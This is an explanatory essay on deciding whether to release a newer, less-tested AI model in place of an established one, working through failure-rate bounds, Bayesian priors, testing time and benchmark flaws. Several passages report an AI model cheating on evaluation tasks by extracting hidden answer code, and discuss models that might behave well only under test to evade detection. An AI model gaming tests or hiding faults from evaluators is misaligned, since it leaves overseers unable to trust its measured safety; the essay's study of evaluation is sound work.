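# Choosing between a long-tested AI model and a newer, less tested one at release

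## The release decision and the two models in it

When a company has a new AI model ready, it usually has an older one in service and has to decide which of the two its users should get. The older model was tested before release and has been tested more since, and its long public use has produced a record of complaints and incidents. The newer model often scores better on the tests it has had, but it has had far fewer.

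The developer can hold back the new model, replace the old model with it, offer both, or release the new one to a small group while everyone else stays with the old one.

Developers took several of these courses in the autumn of 2026. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because the update fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. OpenAI also combined two of the options when it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers and on the same day opened the earlier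 GPT-5.6 Cyber to every approved customer of the same programme, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

The two models here are invented, because commercial and political complications make real cases harder to reason about. Model A is already in use and has produced 3 serious failures on 30,000 tasks representative of what users ask. A serious failure is an outcome bad enough to count against release. The developer lists what qualifies before testing starts, and the list might include deleting a customer's files without permission. Model B, the successor, scores higher than A on capability benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models, and has produced no serious failures in 1,000 tasks.

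| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In service | Ready for release |
| Tasks | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious failures | 3 | 0 |
| Observed failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Capability benchmarks | Lower | Higher |

The same table can be used to argue for either model. B looks safer on the observed failure rates, with zero against A's 1 in 10,000, and it is also more capable. But A has been tested on thirty times as many tasks, the developer can study its three failures, and B's rate has a much wider error bound.

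The table is only part of each model's evaluation record. The full record consists of everything the developer knows about the model from tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), monitoring and incidents, and the conditions under which the developer learned it. The conditions matter because a thousand tasks run with the model's ordinary tools and instructions are different evidence from a thousand run without them, even if the model fails the same number of times.

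### How developers build a model and what they test

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but has no settled way of responding to users. Developers give it one in post-training by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding successful attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. Much of the finished model's behavior, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage, so two models built on the same base can behave quite differently.

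During development, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in the last weeks before release that outside testers may have examined a checkpoint too different from the one the public receives.

Developers continue to change models after release. They may repeat part of the post-training or only rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Any change that makes the model behave differently from the one tested is a version update. Model B could be a light revision of A or be built on a new base model, and the numbers in the table would be the same either way.

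When a model comes out, its developer normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, describes how the company trained the models through reinforcement learning and which evaluations it ran. A system card is the developer's own account, though it may include findings from outside testers.

Those tests measure what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and whether its safeguards hold. The safeguards include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the others. A model that can write a working cyberattack may never do so unprompted, and a determined attacker may still get harmful output from a model that normally behaves well.

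GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship that OpenAI released to the public in July 2026, has results on capabilities, safeguards and propensities. On ExploitBench, which tests the capability to build working software exploits, it scored 73.5% against 47.9% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The company also claimed that the new model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The results on propensities were less favourable. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

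The cheating also made the capability measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

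Safeguards can distort a capability test too. If a model fails to produce an exploit, the tester has to find out whether it lacked the ability or refused. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. METR had both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and what it calls a "railfree" version.

Model B's thousand tasks without a serious failure are what we would expect from a safer model, but they could also come from a model that had only learned to behave well under test. METR had a similar concern about future models. It took some comfort from how overt GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

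### Degrees of being untested

A new model described as "untested" may be a checkpoint that nobody has examined at all. More often, the developer has run its own automated benchmarks and red-teamed the model, and its staff have used it at work. Outside testers may have had it for some days or weeks, and trusted customers may have had a preview. Even this full set of pre-release tests does not show what happens when a very large number of strangers use the model for purposes that no tester thought of.

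Outside testing itself varies in depth. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- AL1: testers send the model requests and read its outputs, with minimal information about how the developer built it.
- AL2: testers also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of output, and can train the model further on their own data.
- AL3: testers have full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

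They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update to an existing model and AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability. So the testing a successor needs depends on how much it differs from its predecessor, which the developer has to judge before the tests are complete.

A newer model may also lack an outside evaluation that its predecessor had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has typically tested leading models before release. In September 2026 it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Citing Politico, ITPro also reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Washington had reportedly dropped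 the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The September models did not necessarily go untested, but comparisons with their predecessors may lack one set of independent results.

Internal use is harder to classify. It can add to a model's record, and METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with bringing relevant incidents to light. But it also exposes the company, and possibly others, to a model whose testing is unfinished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. On that view, the decision about Model B comes well before its public release.

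### The pace of releases and the time for tests

Developers often have to choose between a long-tested model and a newer, less tested one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long each model has led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. This median is only a rough guide to how often any one developer faces the choice, because Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and because the lead passes between companies.

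According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most outside evaluations. That is two thirds of the shortest interval. At this pace, even the older model may have been in use for only a couple of months, and its longer record comes more from heavy use than from age.

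New models may come out less often. OpenAI has added safety requirements that could slow future releases, and Anthropic has said it may hold models back even at a commercial cost, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which draws on reporting by Axios.

TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said that reviewers had six months to test GPT-4 and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. They expected to have less than a week for o3, which was about to be released. Testers also objected that some tests covered less advanced versions than those released to the public, or that OpenAI cited an earlier model's capabilities instead of testing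 the new model.

The complaint was still current in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to do their work, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Harder tests had also become expensive. One evaluation company, asked to build a tougher cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws, found that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

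Both reports rest on what testers told journalists, and testing time has varied. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. There is good evidence that some important models have had a week or less of outside testing, but there seems to be no public count of testing time across all releases, so it is uncertain how common such short periods are.

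Developers reply that automation lets them test faster without testing worse. OpenAI answered the 2025 report by pointing to automated tools and tests on near-final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI later described the evaluation period for GPT-5.6 as its most extensive yet, with human red-teaming and about 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks (some 80 years on a single GPU). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the period included a preview for "trusted partners", which OpenAI had limited at the US government's request to allow for capability assessments.

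The reply is convincing for tests that consist of many similar attempts, such as attacks on a filter, where more chips can replace more days. It is weaker where someone first has to work out what to look for. Finding GPT-4's concerning capabilities, for example, took two months, and Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. A developer's computing power also doesn't help an outside tester who has reached a usage limit.

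In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, giving outsiders more time to examine its models. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine models during training and internal use, so part of its work will come before any decision to release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

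## What a long evaluation record shows

Model A has a long evaluation record because testers have had more time with it. An entry in that record helps with a release decision if it includes the model version tested, the tools and instructions the model had, how the testers chose the tasks, what they counted as a failure, and the number of tasks and failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the testers tried to bring out the harm, which threats they had in mind, how they sampled their attempts and how they scored the answers. For example, a stricter scorer can raise the harm rate even if the model has not changed.

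A high score, a long time on the market and a good reputation often accompany a long evaluation record, but a model can have them without such a record. A high score summarises a single test, usually of capability, and here B has the higher scores. Time on the market gives a model many chances to fail, but it adds to the record only if someone counts the uses and finds the failures. If ten million people used a model and nobody monitored the results, its developer would still not know how often it failed. A reputation may come from real experience, but nobody can trace it to a number of tasks or to the version that performed them.

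### The bounds on the two failure rates

If each task independently has the same probability p of ending in a serious failure, the probability that a model gets through n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Model B, n is 1,000. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have had about 1 chance in 23,000 of a clean record, so the developer can dismiss that rate. If the rate were 0.1%, ten times what testers observed for A, the chance would have been 37%, and the developer can't dismiss it. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate where the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

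(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had not had a disastrous complication with an operation. They said it is valid for more than 30 patients. For B, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 1 failure in 333 tasks.

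Model A has had failures, so the calculation changes a little. The developer now looks for the rate at which three or fewer failures would have had only a 5% chance. For rare events the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the expected number of failures, m = np. The condition is

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.05

and its solution is m ≈ 7.75. Dividing by 30,000 tasks gives an upper bound of 0.026%, or about 1 failure in 3,900 tasks.

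B's upper bound is about 12 times A's, even though B had no observed failures. To match A's bound, B would need about 11,600 tasks without a serious failure. These bounds are one-sided because the developer only needs to know how high the failure rate could be. Published tables often give two-sided intervals, which have higher upper limits. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, for example, lists upper limits of 3.69 for no events and 8.77 for three, which would put B's bound at 0.37% and A's at 0.029%.

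B's bound is high only because 1,000 tasks are too few to support a lower one. It is not an estimate of how often B fails, and B may well be the safer model. A developer who used this method on many models would set the bound too low for at most 5% of them, but this does not mean that B's failure rate has a 95% chance of being under 0.3%. To give a probability for B itself, the developer would first have to assume how likely each failure rate was before the tests.

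### How much the starting assumption matters

Bayesian statisticians call that view a prior. For a failure rate, they usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), because it makes the arithmetic easy. After *r* failures in *n* tasks, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*), whose average is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The prior therefore works like an imaginary record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* tasks, to which the developer adds the real one.

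The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the average is 4/30,002 for A and 1/1,002 for B. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because the result does not depend on the scale they use to express the rate.

| Prior | A: average | A: 95% upper bound | B: average | B: 95% upper bound |
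|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.013% | 0.026% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.012% | 0.023% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

Changing the prior lowers A's average by an eighth and halves B's. Both priors are meant to represent no information, so a developer who prefers B could choose the Jeffreys prior and report half the risk for B. The choice hardly matters with A's record, which is one practical advantage of a long record.

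*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) concludes that these supposedly neutral priors are a poor choice when there have been no failures. Both priors put half of their weight on failure rates above 50%, but nobody would consider releasing a model that might fail at half of its tasks. The paper recommends a prior that includes what people know, and its example is close to the choice between A and B. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients.

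The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. Winkler and his co-authors instead set the average of their prior at the old agent's rate, 0.15%, and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, their average for the new agent's rate is 0.022% and their upper bound is 0.11%.

That makes the new agent look about seven times safer than the old one, which seems too favourable. Even the old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no reaction in 167 patients, so the trial result is only weak evidence of a difference between them. Most of the improvement comes from the shape of the prior, which puts nearly all its weight on rates very close to zero. A developer could build a prior for B from A's record in the same way, but the developer would need a reason to think the two models are similar and should check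 how much the resulting estimate depends on B's own tests.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the rate. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average from a prior based on expert advice. The "conservative" figure would therefore have made her parents less worried than they should have been. The same can happen at release if a developer requires B to be no worse than A but uses A's upper bound of 0.026% instead of the observed 0.01%, which gives B an easier target.

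### What the calculation assumes

To turn A's record into a claim about its next few months of use, a developer has to accept four premises:

- The tests resemble future use.
- The trials are independent of one another.
- Someone notices the failures.
- The model and its surroundings stay the same.

If all four premises hold, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that A's rate of serious failure will be below 0.026%. The mathematics is not in dispute, so the strength of the argument depends on the premises.

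It is hardest to ensure that the tests resemble future use. Suppose that testers drew A's 30,000 tasks from customers who mainly asked it to draft documents, and that the next customers let it run commands on their servers. The 0.026% would still be a sound figure for drafting documents, but that would no longer be the main use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to measure it in one environment and predict it in another. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, even when the task is realistic.

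Trials aren't independent when they repeat the same test. B's testers might have written 100 scenarios and run each in ten slightly different wordings. If the wording made no difference to the outcome, B would have 100 independent trials rather than 1,000, and its upper bound would be 3% rather than 0.3%.

It also fails when a model makes repeated attempts at one goal. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, could complete a dangerous task. Testers often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent at each one separately. In one of the paper's examples, they start the agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it never gets past any of them.

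How reassuring this is depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the 40 results show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing each step stays within the range the tests measured, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case where this assumption fails, in which one hidden circumstance, such as a password that works everywhere, decides the outcome at every milestone, so passing two milestones is no harder than passing one.

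Unnoticed failures can cancel A's advantage. Suppose that A's 30,000 tasks come from public use, where the developer learns of only one serious failure in ten, while expert reviewers read all of B's 1,000 answers and catch every failure. The upper bound on A's true failure rate is then ten times higher, at 0.26%, almost the same as B's 0.3%. The developer will probably hear about deleted files, because the customer will complain, but is much less likely to hear about a subtle error in medical advice that the customer believed.

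The last premise fails if the developer has changed the model during that record. Suppose A's third serious failure came at task 25,000 and the developer then rewrote the system prompt to prevent another. The current version has run only 5,000 tasks, all without a serious failure, and the upper bound based on those tasks alone is 0.06%, more than twice the original figure. The change may have made A safer, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

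### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Even a perfect record under perfect conditions supports only modest claims. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same formula as the rule of three. If a program fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Model A's observed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an office that gave it 5,000 tasks a year would have a 39% chance of at least one serious failure that year. If all of A's users gave it a total of ten million tasks a day, they would have about 1,000 serious failures a day. The acceptable rate for a failure that could kill someone is far lower than anything in A's record.

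Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy were tested, the expected wait for a single failure would be more than 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

The study also examined a possible shortcut, reliability growth modelling. Engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extrapolate the trend to a version they have not tested. For the study's six programs, removing the last bug needed to reach the aviation target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

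Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because engineers find and remove the frequent faults first. The remaining faults are rare, so each repair improves the program less. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

They also offer a rule for perfect records. If a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer has no other information, it has a 50:50 chance of running that long again before its first failure. To infer a median of a billion hours before the first failure, the observer would need to see a billion hours without one. With a uniform prior, the same rule holds for tasks. Model B has about an even chance of completing another 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, and about a 3% chance of completing another 30,000.

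Strong prior beliefs could make up for limited testing, but the confidence would then come from those beliefs rather than the tests. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. A good history with earlier products does not justify such a belief either. If a developer's last four products all met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the fifth only a 5 in 6 chance of meeting it.

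These papers are more than thirty years old, and testing has become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the papers' basic message was still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though others had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. They argued that once computers can run very large numbers of tests, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the method used to decide whether an answer is correct.

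To show with 95% confidence that a language model's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million tasks without a failure. The developer can run many copies of the model at once, so running time may not be a problem. But if a person needed five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 250,000 hours, or more than a hundred years of full-time work. Another model could do most of the checking, but the developer would then have to show that this second model misses almost no failures. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

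Kaur reaches a more encouraging conclusion about more common failures. If a safety team wants to know whether a harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 458 harmless answers multiplies the odds of the lower rate by ten, and many public benchmarks are large enough for this. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 harmless answers only reduce the odds of the higher rate to 0.77 times what they were. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even double the odds of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

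One way to need fewer tests is to make each test more revealing. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failure would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. To know that a real campaign is this good, testers would have to try it on models they already know to be unsafe, and for a catastrophic failure there may be no such models.

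Engineers can also reduce the number of test runs needed by proving that some inputs are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone needs about three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If engineers could prove that 99% of the likely inputs are safe, they would need only 30 million. This works for programs that engineers can analyse logically, and it might work for simple controls around a model, such as a rule that blocks file deletion, but it is hard to see how it could work for a model's answers to open-ended requests.

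### How a record loses value

An evaluation record can be accurate when the developer collects it but much less useful a year later. Benchmarks are the best-documented case, and two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show several of the problems.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a reported bug, and hidden automated tests check the fix. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. The most common flaw was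 a test that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were fairly solvable, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models are this close to its ceiling, because the remaining differences between their scores are weak evidence of differences in ability. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it would mostly have missed problems that models solved too easily because the tests were too lenient.

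Models had also seen at least some of the benchmark's material in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI also found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

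Leaked test answers can distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. The successor's training data is usually more recent, so it is more likely to include a public test and its solutions. B's higher benchmark scores could therefore come partly from training on the answers. A developer can check by giving both models new, unpublished problems.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with human supervision judged 27.4% of them broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

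Some of those passes may have been unearned. In 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Such tests affect a record the same way as a reviewer who misses failures. OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether to release a model, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Both audits come from a company whose own models compete on these benchmarks, but it described its methods in detail and published a finding that contradicted its recent advice.

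Faults like these also affect old results. When OpenAI found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark had been in wide use for 18 months, and every score from that time became less informative. A developer that kept the models' full answers can score them again with better tests, but one that kept only the percentages has to run the models again, and the older model may no longer be available.

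Results on safeguards become less useful as attackers learn. Suppose that A resisted all of 1,000 attempts to get harmful instructions from it before release. The upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind was then 0.3%. If someone later publishes a method that works half the time, the old result still holds for the old attacks, but it no longer describes what A will face. Public attacks also show the developer where A is weak, so the developer can add filters. B may have just as many weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

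The way people use a model also changes, even if nobody attacks it. Suppose that A's 30,000 tasks represented its use a year ago, and that a tenth of today's tasks are of a new kind on which A fails 1% of the time. If A still fails on 1 in 10,000 of the rest, its overall failure rate is now about 0.11%, eleven times the figure in the record and well above the upper bound of 0.026%. To detect this, the developer would have to draw a new sample from current use, because running more tasks of the old kind would never reveal it. A few hundred tasks of the new kind would probably be enough to show the problem.

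## How far evidence about one version applies to the next

When developers evaluate a new version of a model, they usually also cite results from the earlier version. Earlier results used to support a claim about the new version are called carried-over evidence. The developer of Model B has to decide how many of Model A's 30,000 tasks to count as evidence about B, and for which claims.

The strictest rule would be to count none of the old results unless the two systems are identical. One new sentence in A's system prompt would then reset its record to zero tasks. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the safety standard IEC 61508 has this rule for evidence from past use. They find it understandable but too harsh. A small change can sharply reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old results are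 still relevant, only less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

Whether two versions are the same model is a more useful question when asked separately for each claim. They are the same for a claim if nothing that could affect the claim has changed between them. Suppose a developer rewrites the system prompt but keeps the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The two versions are then the same for the claim that the model is capable of writing a certain exploit, but different for the claim that it refuses to. Regulators also apply legal tests of similarity, but those do not change what the evidence supports.

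### What survives each kind of change

**A new system prompt or filter** doesn't change the model's weights, so old measurements of what the model can do mostly still apply, especially if testers ran them without the prompt. Refusal rates and habits measured under the old prompt no longer apply, because the prompt is partly meant to shape them. Even a few examples in a model's input can change its behavior broadly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical or security examples alone led models to give broadly misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what developers and users want) 2% to 17% of the time.

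Adding a filter that only blocks answers is the easiest change to reason about. The new version can fail only on tasks where the old version also failed, so the failure rate cannot rise. Salako and colleagues use this argument for safety monitors in general, but they are not fully certain of it because an added safety component can occasionally make a system less safe. For example, a filter might stop an AI agent halfway through moving a customer's files, after the agent has deleted the originals.

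**More computation per answer** also leaves the weights unchanged. The model reasons for longer or makes several attempts. It can probably still do whatever it could do before, but a finding that it could not do something can no longer be relied on, because it may have lacked only the time to reason. The failure rate per task can change too. Suppose A took 10 actions per task and its three failures reflect a constant risk per action. With 100 actions per task, the same weights would produce a serious failure in about 1 task in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

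**Further post-training on the same base** changes the weights. Capability results still hold approximately, except for skills the new training was meant to improve. The developer should measure refusals, honesty and other propensities again, because post-training shapes them. A's three failures are still good test cases for the new version, even if A's failure rate no longer applies.

**Distillation** means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. If the larger model lacked a dangerous ability, the smaller one probably lacks it too. Reliability is less likely to carry over, because the smaller model may imitate common answers well but unusual ones badly, and serious failures often come from unusual requests. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding that misalignment spreads through distillation. A bad result for the larger model should therefore count heavily against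 the smaller one, while a good result should count only modestly in its favour.

**A new base model** leaves the least evidence that still applies. None of A's failure rates apply to the new model unless the developer has some further reason to think the two are alike. The developer still knows what users ask for, which attacks people attempt, and whether an unchanged filter catches the harmful answers it caught before. It also knows how its earlier models turned out, though Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows that a good history with earlier products can prove little.

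A release often includes several of these changes at once. Only the results that would survive every one of them then carry over.

### The argument from A's safety to B's

Each step of an argument that a developer might make for releasing the newer model needs more support than it first appears to: the older model is safe, the newer one improves on it, and the newer one is therefore safe.

"A is safe" can mean only that A's rate of serious failure is probably below 0.026% on tasks like those in its record.

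The claim that B improves on A usually rests on capability benchmarks, but the argument requires B to have fewer serious failures. B's 1,000 tasks without a serious failure are weak evidence of that, because a model exactly as risky as A would match that record 90% of the time. B could also be better on average but worse on one kind of task, which happens often enough that developers test for it.

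The conclusion also depends on B doing the same job as A. People tend to give a more capable model harder tasks and wider permissions, so B could do more damage than A even if it fails no more often.

The doubts about each step also add up. If the developer is 95% sure of the bound on A and 90% sure that B is no worse than A, then in the worst case it can be only 85% sure that B is below the same bound. The argument places no limit on how bad B might be in the remaining 15%.

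### What "thought to be better" means formally

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) express this argument mathematically in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Engineers in several industries already reason this way about replacements, but the four researchers found no earlier work that defined the reasoning formally.

Each system has an unknown probability of failing on a random task, which we can write as *p*A and *p*B. To think that B is better means to hold a certain degree of confidence, *c*, that B's probability is no higher than A's:

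P(*p*B ≤ *p*A) = *c*

The definition concerns the overall failure rate, so B can meet it and still fail some tasks where A succeeded. The improvement can be of any size.

Ordinary Bayesian inference would then require a complete prior for both failure rates and the relation between them, which hardly anyone could justify. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it finds the one that gives B the highest expected failure rate.

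The simplest case is one where the assessor knows A's rate exactly. With probability *c*, B's rate is at most *p*A. Otherwise B could fail every time, so

expected rate of B ≤ *c* × *p*A + (1 − *c*)

If A's rate is 0.01% and the assessor is 90% confident in the improvement, the bound is just over 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the assessor's 10% doubt, so A's excellent record makes almost no difference to the bound.

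In practice the assessor has only a bound on A's rate, and B has passed some tests. Suppose that the developer is 95% sure that A's rate is at most *a* = 0.026%. The chance that this is true *and* that B is no worse than A is at least *m* = *c* − 0.05. Before any tests, the worst case again has B failing on every task in the rest of the probability. But a model like that could not have completed *n* tasks without a failure. The worst case after testing therefore has the doubtful share of the probability at some rate *z* that is low enough for B to have passed and high enough to raise the average:

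expected rate of B ≤ [*m* *a*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *m*) *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] / [*m*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *m*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

where *z* takes whatever value makes the right-hand side largest. For B's 1,000 tasks and 90% confidence, *z* is about 0.13%.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Bound before B's tests | After 1,000 clean tasks | After 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.058% | 0.029% |
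| 90% | 15% | 0.032% | 0.027% |
| 99% | 6% | 0.028% | 0.026% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.028% | 0.026% |

The bound on the failure rate of the newer model, B, depends heavily on B's own tests. Without them, the bound is 5%, too high to be useful, even if the developer is certain that B is no worse than the older model. If B completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, a developer who is only 90% confident that B is no worse gets a bound of 0.032%. This is about a third of the 0.10% average failure rate that B's tests alone give with a uniform prior.

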